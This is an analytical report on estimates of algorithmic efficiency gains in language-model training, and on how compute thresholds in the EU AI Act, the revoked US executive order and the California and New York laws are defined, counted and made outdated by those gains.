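The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for over 400 language models and used the 231, dating from 2012 to 2023, for which they had a date, a parameter count, the amount of training data and the perplexity on one of three standard tests. Two of those tests consist of Wikipedia articles.

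They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

L = A/(N e^(nt))^α + B/(D e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly growth rates of a model's "effective" size and data. The researchers left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it well. Since compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. Their published constants give n = 0.06 and d = 0.90, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 8.7 months. Their headline figure for the halving time, a median over many resamples of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to effective compute growing by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4.

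Based on these constants, almost all the progress seems to have come from better use of data, but neither n nor d differs significantly from zero. In the fit, a higher estimate of one comes with a lower estimate of the other, so only their sum is reasonably certain.

The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues warned that none of their models directly showed a saving of even 10,000-fold. As a simpler check, they compared the compute of successive models that reached the same perplexity. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months at GPT-2's perplexity, every 6.9 months at Gopher's and every 14.9 months at that of Megatron-LM, an earlier NVIDIA model.

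In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led the study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called one objection potentially devastating. The objection is that the regression assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability varies up to 61-fold between developers. It also estimates that the improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold over its sample period, while the compute of frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

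### Benchmark scores on a single scale

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of how well a model writes software or solves problems. Benchmarks come closer, but models outgrow each one within a few years, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

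score = σ(a(S − H))

where S is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models took several of the tests, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same one. It gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

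To separate compute from better methods, the researchers then assumed

S = k ln C + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. On this scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is worth about 520 times as much compute.

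Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

That figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from just 12 models. The original Llama generation alone gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, their 95% intervals range from 1 to 50. When k is small, compute explains little of the improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to better methods. The researchers could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1 and trusted that result least. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

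A simpler approach is to pick a capability level, list the models that reached it with successively less compute, and draw a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this at several levels. The median result is 16× per year, and weighting the results by judgement gives the 60× in the title. Lines through a handful of models can be very misleading. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two alone implies a yearly factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

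Some evidence suggests much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate roughly the best score that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. If the compute needed for a given score kept falling, this boundary should keep rising. On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to older models still described newer ones well, with an error below 2% in the share of models it covered. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising. Benchmarks near their ceiling can hide progress, but the result suggests that a single rate for "capability" averages over abilities that improve at very different speeds.

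### Testing innovations one at a time

Regressions estimate the total fall in compute without identifying its sources. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team based mainly at MIT trained a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how the compute needed to reach the same loss changed. Most changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving for the modern transformer over an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

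The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted a power law to the loss above the floor:

| Design | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. To match a 2017-style transformer trained with C operations, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute. By these fits, the LSTM needs about 14 times as much compute as a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, and over a thousand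 times as much as one trained with 10^22. The transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its saving grows with the size of the training run.

The team calculated a 3,360-fold total saving in compute for 2023, relative to an LSTM. Moving to a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute contributes a factor of 352, changing to Chinchilla's split a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of the total. The total is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving over the same period is only about 20-fold.

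These totals extrapolate from LSTM runs that all used less than 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a figure taken from a trend line for notable models in 2023. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 and yearly factors from 1.8 to 2.6. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

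### The saving from Chinchilla's split

The team's formula for the gain from changing the split uses the 2022 constants as printed. A developer who follows the 2020 advice with C operations uses

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Putting these into the 2022 formula gives the resulting loss, L. With the best split, the compute needed to reach that loss is

5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

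Dividing C by this amount gives M, the number of times more compute the 2020 split needs:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in brackets are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. At 10^23 FLOP, for example, the 2020 split is 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The size penalty is 0.056 and the data penalty is 0.371, so the loss is 0.427 above the floor. The best split reaches the same loss with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh as much compute.

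The table gives M at several budgets. The last column repeats the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants.

| Training compute under the 2020 split | M, constants as printed | M, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 7.8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 | 17 |

Rounding accounts for part of the difference. The figure of 33 given earlier for 10^25 FLOP uses the unrounded 2022 constants. (The paper also offers a shortcut for large budgets, 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508. It ignores the size penalty and gives only 3 at 10^23 FLOP.)

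Ho and colleagues' 2024 study found a much smaller gain, from 1.75 times at GPT-2's scale to 4 times at PaLM's. At PaLM's compute, the formula above gives 26 times, or 10 times with the corrected constants. These figures are not directly comparable, because Ho and colleagues started from the loss that the 2020 law predicted for its own best split, whereas M is calculated from the loss that the 2022 formula assigns to that split.

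Few developers followed the 2020 split all the way, so they wasted less compute than either calculation suggests. The corrected formula implies that GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as the best split would have needed, PaLM 1.7 times, Gopher 2.0 times and Megatron-Turing NLG 2.9 times. For the models of that period, the move to Chinchilla's split therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly two or three. The larger values of M describe the waste that would have resulted from following the 2020 law to 10^24 FLOP and beyond.

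### Why a single yearly rate misleads

If a method saves more in larger runs, its measured saving grows whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a growth factor of 4.1 a year for the compute of notable models. With a transformer advantage over LSTMs that scales with compute C as C^0.33, the growth in compute alone raises the measured saving by about 60% a year. The paper gives a similar example with modern sparse transformers, whose efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against dense transformers, it doesn't rise at all, because sparsity saves a constant factor of two in the paper's model.

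A developer with a small budget therefore gets less from the same methods than one with a large budget. Estimates from frontier models will overstate how much the compute needed for a small model has fallen, and estimates from small experiments can miss most of the gain at the scale where legal thresholds apply. In an extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough additional compute to exploit them, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. But the bias towards large runs may not be permanent. According to the same paper, developers facing a lasting limit on compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

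Some improvements work at small scale too. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined "speedruns", in which people compete to train a model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Most of the progress in the medium-sized category came from scaling up ideas that had already worked in the small one.

The size of the distortion depends on how much compute grows between the two measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3. Suppose it also trains a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller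 model, so the gain is 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.3 appears only because the company increased its compute.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep improving rapidly on a fixed amount of hardware, and 2.5 is the right figure for that question. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the distortion is small. The distortion can be larger in historical studies. For the LSTM and the transformer, tripling compute between measurements inflates the gain by a factor of 1.4, and increasing it a thousandfold inflates the gain nearly tenfold. A fixed legal threshold also holds compute constant, so the comparison at equal compute is more relevant to a regulator, provided the company makes it near the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed for both calculations.

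### Data quality and post-training

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in network design alone. Scale-dependence and better training data are two other possible explanations. Gains from better data are counted as algorithmic progress because the regressions can't separate the two.

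Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers have replaced much raw web text with filtered and model-written text suited to the tasks they care about. Llama 2 probably still retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does, but benchmarks don't test for that. On this view, part of the measured compute saving comes from no longer training models on such material. Data companies' revenues fit the argument. Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion, which Millidge believes comes mostly from labelling data for large AI developers.

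The MIT team ran no experiments on data. They found published estimates of gains of up to threefold from better datasets and 1.68-fold from better tokenizers, but considered them too uncertain to include in the 3,360-fold total. Loss is also an awkward measure of improvements in data, because text that is easier to predict lowers the loss without making the model more capable.

Distillation makes some efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a developer who first has to train the teacher saves no compute.

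Post-training is an even larger gap in the evidence, since developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI lists estimates that a typical post-training technique improves performance as much as a 5 to 30 times increase in training compute would. For early reasoning models, the estimate is about 10 times on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. These estimates can't be converted into a yearly rate because it is unclear how often gains of this size occur. The 2024 regression excludes post-training by design, and the benchmark studies capture only part of it.

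The price of using a model is also falling, but this is separate from the fall in training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but these also reflect cheaper hardware, competition and overtrained models that are cheap to run. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms make inference about three times more efficient each year. This is close to the 2024 estimate for training but does not confirm it.

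### Estimates from 2026

In the February 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. The table compares the main estimates and shows how long a tenfold fall would take under each, since the EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

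| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly factor | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, relative to an LSTM | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
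| MIRI, overall guess | Benchmark index | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

The ranges aren't directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals, two are personal judgements, and the one in the first row reflects uncertainty about a single exponent. The low estimates are based on loss and cover methods up to 2023, while the high ones are based on benchmarks and include newer models. For recent frontier models, the safest reading seems to be that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, though the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

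Progress may also have sped up since those data end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the twofold figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. IT之家 reports that Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms.

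METR measured how quickly capability rises, not how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. On a scale like Ho and colleagues', where capability rises with the logarithm of compute, doubling the yearly capability gain from better methods squares the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. A factor of 3 would become 9, and a factor of 6 would become 36.

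## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what does crossing one trigger?

Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. How much this matters for a fixed threshold depends on how the law uses it. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold is among the most advanced, a US executive order used a threshold to require reports to the government, and California uses one to define which developers its law covers.

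| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, report incidents and secure the model | European Commission | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Basic duties on documentation and copyright | European Commission | In use, but not binding |
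| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | European Commission | In use, but not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
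| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations in the bill passed in June 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports | State legislature | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |

### The EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP

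The AI Act puts a general-purpose model into a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities. Under the version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name.

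All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, gives providers in the stricter class four more duties. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source developers in this class also lose their exemption from the documentation duties.

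Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Those who follow official technical standards get a stronger legal benefit, a presumption of conformity. However, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins, because they have to allocate the chips in advance anyway. The duty to notify can therefore arise before training starts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute rules as imposing obligations when the training run is complete, which is later than the EU rule requires.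 The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes notification when a developer commits resources to pretraining. It also calls for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that it will exceed the threshold.

The permitted 30% error matters near the threshold. If a provider estimates 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure given earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, the actual total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 within that margin. The provider must keep monitoring the total after its first estimate. It can't restart the count by giving an updated model a new name, because the Commission treats everything the provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model.

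### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the stricter class. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, this is possible only in exceptional cases that rest on the model's "specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

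The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, according to its *General FAQ*. If it rejects them, the provider has been subject to the duties since the model crossed the threshold. Acceptance can be temporary, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

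Because notification can come before training, a provider may have only forecasts to offer. The European Commission accepts predicted benchmark scores and gives "scaling analyses" as an example of how to produce them. Scaling laws can directly affect a legal decision here, so this is where their weaknesses matter most. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits could give estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Forecasting benchmark scores also requires a reliable way to predict them from loss.

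The legal test compares a model with the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that the bar for high-impact capabilities is not fixed and should change as capabilities increase. Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the leading models in 2024 but is well behind those of 2026. Meta could now make a good case that the presumption no longer fits, although the Commission would also consider that the model's compute is nearly four times the threshold. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

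A model that was properly classified by its compute at release may keep that status long after other models have overtaken it. The provider presents its arguments against classification with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at that time. Article 52 lets providers of individually designated models request reassessment after six months, but it gives no equivalent right to providers of models classified by their compute.

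### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP into the stricter class, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Estimated training cost, time or energy use can serve as evidence of compute.

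The rest of the list, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high market impact because of its reach. This is one of the criteria the Commission weighs, but it does not by itself put the model into the stricter class.

These criteria cover several sources of capability that a compute total misses, such as a sparse model's inactive parameters and the tools that an agent uses, both of which can count. But the Commission has to find the model and justify designating it. Under its guidelines, a company currently has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute threshold or when it becomes the provider of a model that already had high-impact capabilities by heavily modifying it. A company with a very capable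 model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP can wait for the Commission to approach it, and its stricter duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. If a company's model crosses the threshold and the company fails to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the date of the crossing.

### What counts towards the EU total

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines list several exceptions.

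| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the final model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | No |
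| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The EU rule on discarded samples covers much more than the 6ND formula. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The EU count therefore includes some inference. Ansari says the AI Act does not address inference, which is true of compute used to answer users but not of compute used to produce private training data.

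Generating K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens with the hypothetical model described earlier would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This compute counts toward the total if the data stay private but not if they are publicly accessible, even though the trained model would be identical. The Commission makes this exception because a developer may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other public text.

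The EU rule also treats merging and distillation differently, although both transfer the abilities of specialist models to a single model. The K2-Horizon team merged the weights of five specialists, so the compute used to train all five counts toward the threshold. DeepSeek combined its V4 specialists through distillation, and the compute used to train teacher models does not count. A developer close to the threshold therefore has a legal reason to prefer distillation, whether or not it produces the better model.

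The exception for teachers excludes even more compute when the teacher is a frontier model. Llama 3 8B benefited from a teacher trained with 53 times as much compute, none of which would count toward the 8B model's total. A regulator would have difficulty including this compute, since one teacher can train many students and developers often use models whose compute they don't know. But excluding it leaves out a large contribution to the student's capability.

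### The 10^23 indicator and modified models

The guidelines also use compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. For this threshold, the provider counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, not the full cumulative total.

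The 10^23 FLOP indicator has exceptions above and below it. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

The Commission started from a passage in the Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general-purpose. It examined eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting indicator of 10^23 FLOP depends heavily on overtraining. Under C = 6ND, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on 16.7 trillion tokens, or 16,700 per parameter. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the same model would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 1/800 of the indicator.

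The figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of a compute-optimal model. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 29 billion parameters. A provider could train a 20-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the indicator. The Commission would then have to rely on the exception for models that show generality despite their low compute.

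The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The new provider's documentation, copyright and data-summary duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the safety duties.

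The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, one third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. The ratio seems to leave a gap just above that threshold. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the modification is only 28% of the original, so by this indicator the company is not a provider and has no duty to notify. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could still judge such a case individually.

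### Enforcement and the unchanged EU figure

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission can now request information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers when those are not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

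Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. It amends the thresholds through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

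The Commission has considered revising the threshold for more than a year. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

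By April, however, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The same article reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text still has the 10^25 figure.

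The Commission also postponed work on the other route into the stricter class. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that lists rules on the criteria for designating models as low priority. Annex XIII still applies, but providers below the threshold have less guidance on when the Commission might designate their models.

### The revoked US reporting trigger

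President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a compute threshold above which companies had to report to the federal government. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not require a licence or forbid a release.

The reporting duty applied above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This 10^23 threshold is unrelated to the EU's indicator for general-purpose models. The order also covered computing clusters with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

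These provisional figures applied until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, which the Secretary was to update regularly. The order gives no reasons for the numbers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The main threshold was about five times higher, so it was probably meant for the next generation of models. The much lower figure for biology would make sense if officials worried that a small, specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

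The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's threshold was easy to update because a cabinet secretary could change it without Congress, but a new president could also end the scheme without Congress.

### State laws

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for a "frontier model", and anyone who trains or begins training one is a "frontier developer". The definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, includes compute that the developer plans to use. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

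Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, count as "large" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

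California and the EU could reach different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on generating private synthetic text for pretraining. The EU would count all three, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just below California's threshold of 10^26. The state could disagree, because the definition is not clearly limited to the items it lists.

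SB 53 has no procedure for contesting the classification of a model above the compute threshold or for designating a model below it. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow a federal definition where doing so is consistent with the law's purposes.

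Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer can multiply parameters by tokens before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only after training it. Compute does less well on outside verification because companies usually keep the relevant records internal. Revenue is often easier to check, but it measures the size of a business rather than the danger of a model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with two conditions for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million. If the price of computing halved, that would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. A dollar threshold allows more training compute as hardware gets cheaper, even while better algorithms get more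 out of each operation.

The same bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap left by the EU's exception for teacher models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

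### How the legal form affects an ageing threshold

Suppose better methods let a company train one of the world's most capable models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the model if its staff noticed it and gathered enough evidence. Under Executive Order 14110, the company would not have had to report the model. Officials could have lowered the threshold, but they would have lacked the information that might have persuaded them to. California's definition would not cover the model, and the state could not make an exception to include it.

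Suppose a company trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In the EU, the provider can contest the presumption, but this takes time, and the duties apply in the meantime. If dozens of providers did this at once, the Commission would have to spend its limited staff time on weak models. The executive order would have required the company to file one more report, a small burden for a company that can afford such a run. California's law applies in full for as long as its definition stands, except that a developer with less than $500 million in revenue avoids the heavier duties.

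## What does a fixed threshold capture as training methods improve?

A threshold fixed in FLOP becomes outdated in two ways. Better training methods let developers reach a worrying capability with less compute, so more of the models that deserve scrutiny fall below the threshold. As training budgets grow, more models exceed it, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. Raising the threshold reduces the second problem but worsens the first, and lowering it does the opposite.

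### The drift in numbers

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers chose the threshold takes 10^25/g^t FLOP after t years. A developer who still uses just under 10^25 FLOP then gets a model that would originally have needed nearly 10^25 × g^t FLOP. The table uses a factor of 3, close to the 2024 estimate based on loss, and a factor of 6, the central estimate in Ho and colleagues' 2025 benchmark study.

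| Years later | Compute for the original capability, g = 3 | Same, g = 6 | Original compute that a run just under 10^25 FLOP now matches, g = 3 | Same, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

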